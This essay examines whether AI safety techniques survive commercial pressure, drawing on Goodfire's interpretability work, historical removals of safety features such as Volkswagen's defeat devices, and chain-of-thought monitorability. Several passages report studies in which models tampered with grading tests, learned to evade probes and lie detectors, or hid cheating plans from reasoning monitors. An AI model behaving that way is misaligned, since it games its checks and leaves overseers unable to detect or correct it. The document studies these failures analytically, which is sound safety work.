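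If OpenAI is paying, this is the best example so far of a leading developer buying interpretability partly for safety. It would also weaken Nanda's argument that such developers would rather do the work themselves. But the programme is a pilot that began weeks ago, and OpenAI has described it as part of its commitments under a political agreement, the White House Accord. Neither OpenAI nor Goodfire has yet shown that examining a model's internal activity found a dangerous fault that other tests missed.

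### What buyers would be paying for

Most of the commercial uses pay for something other than the detection of deception and similar hidden problems, as the table shows.

| Use | Who has a reason to pay | Does the payment cover the part that matters to safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer, to make a filter cheaper | Mostly not, because the people protected are outsiders, but the filter costs very little |
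| Reducing false statements | Customers who rely on the answers | Yes for ordinary mistakes, but not for deliberate deception |
| Finding faults in training data | Developers | Partly, because the same search can find dangerous faults and merely annoying ones |
| Scientific discovery | Research institutes and medical companies | No, although it can pay for tools that safety researchers also use |
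| Explaining decisions | Banks and other regulated businesses | Partly, if the explanation has to match what the model really did |
| Examining a model before release | The developer, after an accident or under outside pressure | Yes, but few ordinary customers would notice if it stopped |

The second row needs care because false statements are easily confused with lies. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on claims that Gemini had labelled false, whatever the reason for the error. When a model lies, stating a falsehood while representing the truth internally, its activations may be quite different. Customers would gladly pay to detect such lies, but nobody has yet built a lie detector reliable enough to sell.

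Scientific customers could still help safety by paying for shared tools. A method for finding concepts in a DNA model may also work on a language model, and the revenue could fund a research team that works on both. Goodfire's decision to stay independent suggests its founders care about more than the sale price. But if most of its income came from biology, its investors would have good reason to want its best researchers working on biology.

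## When commercial use weakens the safety check

A developer can use interpretability to examine a finished model for hidden faults, or to steer training to improve the model. Customers have more reason to pay for better training, but using interpretability in training may make the examination unreliable. If training rewards a model when a probe's readings indicate honesty, the model may become honest, or it may learn to lie in ways that the probe doesn't detect, and the readings would look equally good in both cases.

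### Why a check has to stay out of training

An exam measures what students know only if they haven't already seen the questions. For the same reason, AI researchers keep some tests out of training, and these are called held-out checks. Amodei wants interpretability to be one. In a footnote to the essay where he announced Anthropic's search for a commercial advantage, he described RLHF and similar methods as the training set for alignment, and interpretability as the test set. RLHF might reward a model for merely appearing aligned, so developers need evidence that is unaffected by training.

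Amodei concluded that developers should be very hesitant to train their production models on interpretability results, because the check would then no longer be independent. They should also avoid consulting it too often while adjusting a model, since each adjustment leaks a little information from the test into the training.

Retraining until a model passes a safety check weakens the check more slowly than training on it directly, but the effect can still matter. Suppose a check catches 95% of deceptive models, and a developer whose model fails changes the training and tries again. If every new model is just as deceptive and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 models passes is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. If one passes and the developer stops there, it has selected a deceptive model that the check misses, even though it never trained on the check.

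Selling interpretability can be consistent with Amodei's rule. A bank that wants reasons for a mortgage decision only needs to inspect the model, not change it. Selling interpretability conflicts with the rule when it is sold as a way to improve training.

### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's February 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, aims to improve training. McGrath wants developers to see what a model is learning during training, not only when they test it afterwards, and to choose what it learns from each example. Goodfire calls this intentional design.

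For each example, training calculates a small change to the model's parameters that would make the desired text more likely. A single change can affect several behaviors at once. McGrath gives the example of training on many texts in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The trained model gets better at mathematics, but it also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the model's internal activity into concepts that people can name, and estimates how strongly the change would affect each one. For the pirate text, the affected concepts also included encouraging language and sentences beginning with "So", which nobody had meant to teach.

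A developer with such a list could keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. McGrath hopes that a plain request to stop talking like a pirate will eventually be enough. A language model could also make this choice for each example, guided by written principles.

Deleting the unwanted part of the change doesn't work, because the model finds another way to represent pirate talk if the data keep rewarding it. McGrath therefore wants methods that make the wanted behaviour the easiest to learn, rather than methods that "fight" training. Goodfire's methods so far handle only fairly simple behaviours, and a concept's meaning inside the model can drift during training, which makes the tools outdated.

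*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole collections of human preferences. It uses interpretability to find the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and lets developers respond to each concept separately. This could reduce sycophancy, which would make a model safer and more pleasant to use. But a developer who uses a tool's readings to remove sycophancy can't then treat the same readings as independent evidence that it is gone.

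### A probe that supplied the reward

Goodfire's work on false statements was its first public demonstration of intentional design. Probes scored Gemma's attempts to withdraw or correct doubtful claims, and training rewarded the attempts that scored well. Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a copy of the model that training did not change, to keep Gemma from learning to fool them.

Write P for the probe's score and y for the answer. F(y) is the frozen copy's internal activity when it reads the answer, and M(y) is the activity of the model in training. The reward could be either

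P(F(y)) or P(M(y))

Training changes M but not F. If the reward is P(M(y)), the model can score better by writing a better answer or by representing the same answer differently internally. If the reward is P(F(y)), only a different answer can raise the score, though the model might still find wrong answers that score well.

The frozen copy also rules out a much more dangerous method, in which training calculates exactly how to change the model's internal activity to improve the probe's score. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath, McGrath calls this method an extremely bad idea because it makes evading the probe almost trivial.

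The reward probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activity and used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. The chosen corrections succeeded about as often as when the probes read the frozen copy, though this result comes from a single training run. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't become more accurate just by making fewer claims.

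A separate set of probes first flagged the doubtful claims, and training never rewarded the model for fooling these probes. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. Judging whether training weakened the probes would also require the same figures for the original Gemma.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to use this method because the probes are much cheaper than Gemini. But the experiment lasted only about 360 training steps. McGrath said in the interview that too much training made the model somewhat incoherent before it learned to evade the probe. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to do so with further training, and in their summary they call the probe's survival "only a first data point".

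Factual claims are also unusually easy to check. Gemini could look them up on the web, so Goodfire could tell whether Gemma had really become more accurate, but nobody can look up whether a model is secretly pursuing a different goal. Balsam said he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that using them might never be wise for some purposes.

### When models learned to evade a monitor

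OpenAI found an early case of a monitor failing in this way. In 2025 Baker and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to get a high score without doing what the task was meant to teach. The models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer, often revealed their plans to cheat. According to the summary in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), penalising these plans encouraged models to disguise their reasoning. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says the cheating at first became rarer, then returned without appearing in the reasoning.

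Training can degrade probes too. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI report that Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar evasion in 2026 when they used deception probes directly in reinforcement learning. Taufeeque's team could prevent it by keeping the model close enough to its starting point or by weighting the probe's penalty heavily enough.

FAR.AI has also tested a more indirect method, which uses a lie detector only to label training data. Answers the detector flags go to a careful, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheaper one who is easily fooled. In experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the labels favoured a lie over the truth 12% of the time when the detector flagged it and 73% of the time when it didn't. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, the average lie wins only about 12.5% of comparisons, so a model does better by telling the truth.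 But a model that learned to tell only the lies the detector misses would win 73%. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced the method, concedes that the method doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

The method worked better with larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies, 14% of the answers from a model with 405 billion parameters were undetected lies, compared with 34% for a model with 1 billion. Refitting the detector to the trained models hardly changed the results. However, the detector sometimes flagged more than half of truthful answers when its training data differed too much from the task.

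The most detailed evidence of evasion comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The researchers gave a small open model coding problems with a loophole that let it tamper with the tests that graded its work. The model lost points whenever a probe or a second language model flagged cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating, although the monitors had been highly accurate before training.

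The rewards explain why accuracy before training was a poor guide. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, and being caught cost 3. If the monitor catches a share d of cheating, the average reward for cheating is

3.5 − 3d

If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns an average of 0.8 points, less than the 1.25 or so the model could expect from trying to solve the problem. But if the model finds a kind of cheating that the monitor catches only half the time, the average rises to 2.0. Simulated monitors whose mistakes were random did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn.

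When the monitor was a probe, the models first cheated in ways it already missed. Once cheating was common, their internal activity also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, even though training never calculated how to produce it. These probes read the model being trained. Having them read a frozen copy instead, as Goodfire did, would have removed the reward for shifting internal activity, but not the reward for cheating that the probe already missed.

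A training method can succeed while the safety check gets worse. Wong and colleagues built a better probe from examples of cheating on the same task, and it suppressed the cheating. But in new runs, the probe's score for the same text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as in the runs where ordinary probes had failed. A developer who looked only at the model's code would have missed this drop.

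*Steering RL Training*, an earlier test on the same task, was more reassuring. A probe penalty eliminated cheating in all three runs, whereas models trained without a safeguard cheated 79% of the time. The later study ran each setup ten times and trained for twice as long, though its ordinary probes also learned from less relevant examples. A short trial may therefore miss evasion that appears with more training.

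Models don't always learn to evade monitors. On tasks involving medical advice and biographies, Wong and colleagues used improved monitors to reduce cheating to the level before training in some setups. In the 2026 study *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained models directly against probes. When the probes stayed fixed, a model could satisfy them completely and still comply with harmful requests, but newly fitted probes could still detect the harmfulness. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the models became safer and more honest, and new probes still worked afterwards.

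### Should developers train on a model's internal activity?

Goodfire's essay started a dispute among AI safety researchers in February 2026. Mowshowitz had called training a model against the tools used to monitor it "the most forbidden technique", and the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* asked whether Goodfire was now doing this. One participant thought Goodfire's plan might be different because it selects what the model learns instead of punishing bad thoughts after a detector finds them. Another replied that this would help only if researchers understood everything the model was learning, because otherwise the training pressure would shift to the parts they didn't understand.

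A third participant was open to the general idea but had no opinion on Goodfire. People feel compassion for a distant friend because of what they believe about the friend, not what they can see. The brain therefore seems to base some rewards on its own beliefs, and compassion doesn't wear off with age. An AI might benefit from something similar, but nobody yet has a good theory of which designs would be safe.

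Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Some goals are hard to specify through behaviour alone, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching. All training also optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda saw no fundamental reason this should be acceptable for behaviour but forbidden for internal activity. Researchers can find out how easily training breaks each tool.

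Critics answered that the order of the checks matters. A developer that trains on behaviour can still look for trouble in the model's written reasoning and then in its internal activity, but one that trains on the internal activity may have nothing left to examine if the warning signs there disappear. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, some of which might still work after simple probes had failed, and doubted that it was yet a good enough test for its loss to matter much.

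The critics' best argument was about commercial incentives. One critic expected AI companies to use any profitable technique unless someone had already shown that it hid bad behaviour, rather than first checking that it didn't. Nanda thought outsiders could easily do that research. But outsiders need to know what the technique is, and McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire withholds some of its work, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case a method proves dangerous.

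Nanda worried most about methods that keep refitting the probe, because the model might eventually become impossible to probe. A commenter disagreed, and evidence from the 2026 study with continuously updated probes supports the commenter so far, although Nanda could still turn out to be right with much longer training.

In the discussion under *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic said Goodfire's whole value to customers was measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. McGrath replied that this was only one of the company's directions. He would endorse the techniques for a risky training run, such as one for a leading new model, only with a strong way to keep training and testing separate. He thought the leading developers were unlikely customers, but wouldn't promise to turn them away, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools and because a safe training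 method would be useless if nobody used it.

Goodfire's later agreement with OpenAI does not necessarily involve rewarding a model for a probe's score. But if OpenAI repeatedly changes its training until Goodfire's tools find nothing, Amodei's second warning applies.

### Training with some methods and testing with others

McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability methods in training and keeping another for testing. Training methods have to run constantly, so they must take little compute. A developer tests a finished model far less often, so it can use slower, more thorough methods. Goodfire suggests reserving activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's internal activity) and AI agents that investigate the model for testing.

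This would work best if the two sets of methods failed in different ways. Suppose a training method and a testing method each miss 10% of deceptive models. Training against the first tends to leave only the deception that it misses, so what matters is how often the testing method misses those same cases. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' mistakes, the share is

0.1 + 0.9ρ

The testing method misses 10% of these cases if there is no correlation, 55% if the correlation is 0.5, and all of them if it is 1. The real miss rate could be higher, because a model might learn to evade the training method in a way that also defeats the testing method.

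The main objection, which McGrath concedes in a footnote, is that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. All of them could therefore fail at once on a model that stopped fitting that assumption. He is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns, but Nanda didn't know whether training against a probe would break the oracles too. Using a different tool is therefore not enough without measuring whether it fails on the same cases.

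### How to tell whether the check still works

A technique could easily survive in the market after it has stopped working as a safety check, because customers notice when a model makes fewer mistakes but not when a probe can no longer catch a dangerous one.

After a model is trained, a probe may raise fewer alarms because the model deceives less or because the probe misses more. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are deceptive before training, and the probe catches 90 of them. After training, it catches only nine. Perhaps only ten answers are now deceptive and the probe still catches 90% of them, or perhaps 100 still are and it misses 91. To tell these apart, researchers need cases they have labelled without using the probe.

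They should then test both the original probe and a newly fitted one on the trained model. The table shows how to read the results.

| Behaviour on the labelled cases | Original probe | New probe | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Works | Works | The training succeeded and the check survived |
| Improved | Fails | Works | The check needs refitting before anyone relies on it |
| Unchanged | Fails | Works | The model evaded one probe, but another can still catch it |
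| Improved | Fails | Fails | The product is better, but this kind of check no longer works |
| Unchanged | Fails | Fails | The problem remains and probes can no longer find it |

A probe can also fail in a way that is easy to repair. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe that should give a positive score only when a model can derive the answer to a problem. In ten training runs that ended badly, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, so the old cut-off of zero would have misjudged many of them. But problems with a derivable answer averaged between +22 and +27, and given a random problem of each kind, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time. A higher cut-off would therefore recover most of the information.

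Models change during any training, so researchers should compare the trained model with one that had the same training without the interpretability signal. They should also have both models read the same dishonest answers, because a model that has stopped lying produces no lies to test the probe on.

Deception is harder to label than factual errors, but researchers can plant it in a model. Anthropic has run an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and several others tried to find it. Many succeeded, some using interpretability. McGrath wants serious exercises like this before anyone uses intentional design on a leading model. Researchers could plant the same fault in two groups of models, train only one group with interpretability, and give both to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors find the fault less often in the models trained with interpretability,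 the training has weakened the check, even if it has also improved the product.

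## Safety features removed or weakened for performance

Training can weaken a safety check without anyone intending it. People also switch off safety features on purpose, because the features reduce power or speed, or cost money. AI companies seldom publish such decisions, but regulators and accident investigators have documented several in other industries.

### Volkswagen's emission controls

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was about to set much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen planned to market the cars as "clean diesel". According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people responsible realised they couldn't design an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions tests.

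Official emissions tests follow a standard driving pattern, which regulators publish. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern and ran the emission controls properly during the test. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the rules allowed.

Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after detecting a test, and they added the angle of the steering wheel to the signals used to detect one. Volkswagen falsely described the update as a fix for durability and emissions problems.

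Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and the people who breathed their exhaust bore most of the risk. In *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, Alexander and Schwandt (2022) used the cars' spread across the country to measure the harm. In the working-paper version, a 10% increase in car exhaust caused by the cheating raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8%.

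Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen misled regulators about the cause for another 18 months. It agreed to pay $4.3bn in criminal and civil penalties, on top of settlements of $14.7bn and $1bn over the cars and the damage they did. Together these come to about $34,000 per car. But a company that had put its chance of getting caught at 5% would have calculated an expected cost of only $1,700 per car.

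The emission controls were still needed. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists repairs that the agency approved from 2017 onwards for most of the affected models. The EPA rejected a repair that Volkswagen proposed for Passats with manual gearboxes.

### Owners who remove emission controls

Many owners of diesel pickup trucks have disabled their trucks' emission controls. According to the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some want to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, while others want more power or better fuel economy. They can replace the exhaust filters and catalysts with a hollow pipe, then install software that keeps the engine's warning light off.

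The EPA estimated the scale of this from the sales records of 26 companies, counting one truck for each copy of the software sold because a copy normally works on only one truck. It concluded that owners removed the controls from more than 550,000 trucks in about a decade, or roughly 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with them. Over their lifetimes, those trucks will emit more than 570,000 extra tons of NOx, an effect on the air similar to adding nine million trucks with working controls. The true number could well be higher, because the EPA counted only complete removals and only sales by companies it had investigated.

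Under emission rules, modern diesel pickups emit about one-fiftieth as much NOx as those of the 1980s and have more than twice the standard power. But an owner who is thinking about removing the emission controls compares the truck with the same truck without them, not with one from the 1980s. The alignment tax is likewise measured by comparing an AI model with the same model without a safety technique, so developers may have reason to remove the technique even while models are becoming both safer and more capable.

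Some truck owners pay thousands of dollars to have their emissions monitoring software disabled. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that did this remotely for up to $4,500 a truck and brought in $4.3m in two years. A court sentenced its owner to four months in prison and a fine of $25,000, about 0.6% of that revenue.

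Truck owners risk much less. In 2020 an individual could face a penalty of up to $4,819 for tampering, but federal officials concentrate on the companies that make, sell and install the equipment. For an owner with a 1% chance of paying the full penalty, the expected cost is about $48.

Enforcement has since weakened, although the law hasn't changed. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* describes a January 2026 order that told federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over these devices and to drop pending cases. The Justice Department had adopted a new legal theory, disputed by the EPA's career lawyers, that such tampering is only a civil offence. In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes. The change in prosecutors' priorities reduced the expected penalty (f in the survival condition), and a later president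 could raise it again just as quickly.

A developer that publishes its model's parameters is in much the same position as a truck manufacturer. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download it can retrain it to comply. The safeguard then has to survive users' preferences as well as competition between developers.

### Automatic braking on Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had left the factory with a system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

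The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the companies' reasons for switching off Volvo's system in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brakes also had no rule for which system to follow if both sent commands. With Volvo's system off, Uber could test its software without first solving these problems.

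Uber had also restricted emergency braking by its own software. When the software recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting. If the hardest braking its design allowed could no longer prevent the crash, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. According to the NTSB's preliminary explanation, Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). This was closer to trading safety for performance than the radar problem was, because a car that brakes for every false alarm is unpleasant to ride in and hard to test.

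Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator that night had spent about a third of her driving time looking down. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators.

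Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with Volvo's system switched on. Its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. Uber also removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were now limited to 25 mph instead of 45. The two systems did conflict, but Uber could have fixed that before the fatal crash.

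Uber switched off its car's automatic braking, which got in the company's way and which no federal standard required in 2018. It left the air bags and every other federally required system working throughout.

### A security protection on Ubuntu

Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. In 2018 researchers published attacks, including one called Spectre, that exploit this guesswork to steal data. The fixes made many computers slower.

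In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind the operating system Ubuntu, agreed to disable a protection against Spectre in the software that runs calculations on Intel's graphics chips. The reported speed gain was up to 20%, though PC Gamer explains that this applies to certain computing tasks on Linux and not to games.

In a statement quoted in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025), the companies said that the kernel, the core of the operating system, already guarded against Spectre, so a second layer of protection no longer added enough security to justify the loss of speed. The graphics software would warn anyone running a modified kernel without Spectre protection. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agreed with the decision because the attacks are difficult and criminals have easier ways into a computer.

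One of his readers pointed out that the argument covers only attacks that researchers already know about, and that few attacks may be known simply because few people have looked. Another kept similar protections on an everyday laptop but turned them off on powerful machines that never connect to the internet, where the performance gain was as much as 30%. This was a sensible trade-off, and it was possible because the same person got the speed and bore the risk.

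A redundant protection can still be worth keeping, because engineers add backups for cases in which the main protection fails. A backup's value depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the main protection, and the same is true of separate methods for training and testing a model. Intel and Canonical were in effect claiming that their two protections mostly failed in the same cases. Uber's operator and Volvo's automatic brake were much less likely to fail together, because an operator distracted by a phone doesn't stop the brake from working.

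### Readable reasoning in AI models

A model's readable chain of thought may be the AI safety feature most at risk from a similar trade-off. A person or a second model can read this reasoning and sometimes catch a plan to cheat or deceive before the first model carries it out. This monitoring is cheap and doesn't require interpreting the numbers inside the model.

The ability to oversee models by reading their reasoning was a by-product of training for performance, so developers didn't have to pay for it separately. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so on a long problem it benefits from writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Developers trained models to reason at length because this helped the models solve harder problems. The reasoning was in ordinary language because the models had learned to write from human text.

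*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early model, R1-Zero, that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, with no reward for readability. The model became far better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If the intended language was English and 900 of 1,000 words were in English, the reward was 0.9.

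This reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept it. This is a small example of a developer accepting lower performance for something that helps oversight. It still fits the claim that safety techniques must be profitable to survive, because DeepSeek's stated reason was that people preferred readable text. The reward also captures little of what a supervisor needs, since a model can write in consistent English and still leave out its real reasons.

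Users can favour readable reasoning only if they see it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons, and showed them a summary, which can be easy to read even if the original is not. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the hidden text, and its engineers presumably find readable reasoning useful when something goes wrong, but these needs put less commercial pressure on the company to keep reasoning readable than complaints from millions of customers would.

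In July 2025 researchers from several leading AI companies, universities and safety organisations warned that developers could easily lose this form of oversight. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), describes several ways it could happen:

- Longer training that rewards only correct results could let the reasoning drift into a private shorthand.
- Training the reasoning to look good could teach models to hide their plans, as OpenAI had already found with reward hacking.
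- Training only the final answer to look good could have a similar effect, because the same model writes both.
- New kinds of model could reason without producing text at all.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning was much harder to monitor. They did not present monitoring reasoning as sufficient by itself, because a model may be able to do some harmful things without writing out any reasoning, and the reasoning it does write may not reflect what it is doing.

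Some evidence of drift soon appeared. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that were difficult to interpret. But *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had done little to make them harder to monitor.

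Guan and colleagues also identified what they called a monitorability tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it may need more computing power. If the large model answers a question for 1 cent and the small one for 1.5 cents, a developer that chooses the small one pays 50% more for better oversight. Customers would notice the higher price or the slower answer, but not the better oversight.

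Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text could sacrifice much more performance if models can reason better without it. Each time a model writes a token, it reduces thousands of internal numbers to one choice from a fixed vocabulary, which carries at most about 17 bits of information if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested a small model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead. On a logic task that required planning, the model answered 97% of questions correctly, compared with 78% for written reasoning, and needed far fewer steps. On school mathematics, it scored 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning.

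Those results come from a small, old model, so they don't show that reasoning without text would beat written reasoning in a commercial product. The commercial danger is that if the method became clearly better at useful work, a developer that kept to written reasoning would fall behind on ability, speed or price, and most customers would have little reason to compensate it for that.

### Have AI developers removed safeguards?

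It is hard to find a clear public case of an AI developer removing a working safeguard from a released model just to improve performance. Developers have loosened restrictions, but most known examples have another explanation or involve several motives.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closest to a case of safety being weakened for performance. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a faulty update, active for 16 hours, that gave Grok instructions to be engaging and not to worry about offending people. xAI said these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make its replies more engaging. It removed them and apologised. As with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o three months earlier, the company mistakenly weakened a safeguard in favour of user appeal, then restored it within days because of public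 embarrassment.

OpenAI loosened some restrictions deliberately. In March 2025 it began letting ChatGPT make images of public figures and, in some educational or neutral contexts, of hateful symbols. OpenAI presented this as a move from blanket refusals to a more precise policy aimed at preventing real harm. In October Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT because of users' mental health problems. Altman said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems, and that OpenAI now had better tools for handling serious cases.

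Altman, like Intel and Canonical, treated a broad protection as unnecessary once a more precise one was in place. Later that month OpenAI reported that an updated model gave unsuitable answers in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. This supports his argument, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a warmer chatbot, and outsiders couldn't test what would have happened with both protections in place.

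Whether a change weakens a safeguard or corrects excessive refusals depends on how it affects refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. An update that lowers the harmless figure to 1% and leaves the dangerous figure at 95% corrects excessive refusals. If the update also lowers the dangerous figure to 80%, the share of dangerous requests that succeed quadruples from 5% to 20%. Customers would welcome both updates, and a company that reported only the fall in needless refusals could describe both the same way.

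Companies can also weaken their safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is almost a written statement of the racing problem, but the revision doesn't change any filter or model until someone acts on it. It is therefore evidence of what a company may do under pressure, not of what it has done.

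The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that developers keep their safeguards, because removals would be hard to see. A developer can adjust a filter on its own servers without telling anyone. New models usually arrive with new training, instructions and filters, so an outsider who notices a difference can't easily tell what caused it. Internal monitoring is even less visible, since no customer would notice if it stopped.

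Official tests may also miss the removal of a safety feature. West Virginia's researchers exposed Volkswagen only because they measured cars in ordinary use. Similarly, AI testers would need to test the service customers receive, repeatedly and from accounts the developer can't recognise as a tester's. This would reveal only changes in the model's answers, so an auditor would also need records of which internal safeguards were running and when.

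### What went with removal and what with retention

| Safety feature | Gain from removing it | Who bore most of the risk | Who could notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emission controls | Diesel cars that more people would buy | The public | Anyone who measured emissions on the road | Cut back until regulators intervened |
| Emission controls on diesel pickups | More power, better fuel economy or less maintenance | The public | An inspector who checked the truck | Many owners removed them |
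| Volvo's automatic braking | Testing without making two systems compatible | Other road users | Uber and Volvo | Restored after a death |
| Spectre protection in Intel's graphics software | Up to 20% more speed | Mostly the computers' users | Anyone, because the companies explained it openly | Disabled, with protection in the kernel |
| DeepSeek's reward for consistent language | Slightly better performance | Users and anyone relying on oversight | Users who read the reasoning | Kept |

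The size of the gain from weakening a safety feature explains little by itself about the harm that follows. Weakening Volkswagen's emission controls and the Spectre protection brought substantial gains in both cases, but only Volkswagen's decision is known to have done serious harm. Unlike Volkswagen's, the Spectre decision was public, left another protection in place, and put most of the risk on people who also benefited.

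Making removal illegal was not enough to prevent it. Volkswagen and the truck owners both broke the law, and the chance of getting caught was low enough that many people took the risk. The feature stayed where a clear rule applied to the finished product, as with the air bags in Uber's test cars. A law requiring an AI safeguard would therefore need regular checks on the deployed system as well as on the version the developer submits for testing.

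Features also stayed or came back when somebody with power over the product would notice, or did notice, that they were missing. DeepSeek's users could see whether the reasoning was readable. Uber restored automatic braking after a death made its absence impossible to ignore. A developer worried about rare disasters could learn far too late if it takes a disaster to show that a feature was needed.

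These cases can't show how often companies remove safety features, because four of the five are known only because someone removed one. They are better evidence of when it happens. They suggest that readable reasoning is fairly safe from removal while it helps models solve problems and customers can see it. If models come to reason better without text, or if customers see only summaries, it will have about as little protection as Volvo's braking system had before the crash.

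## What keeps techniques that do not pay

Techniques that last despite losing money test the claim that safety techniques must be profitable to survive competition. Such techniques are common outside AI. American firms controlled pollution for decades at a large net cost, and most did so because the law required it. AI has fewer and much more recent examples, which depend on companies' own commitments, new laws, or buyers and governments willing to pay.

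### Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests

The best candidate from AI is a set of filters that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. One classifier, itself a language model, reads each request. Another scores the answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of rules. For instance, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

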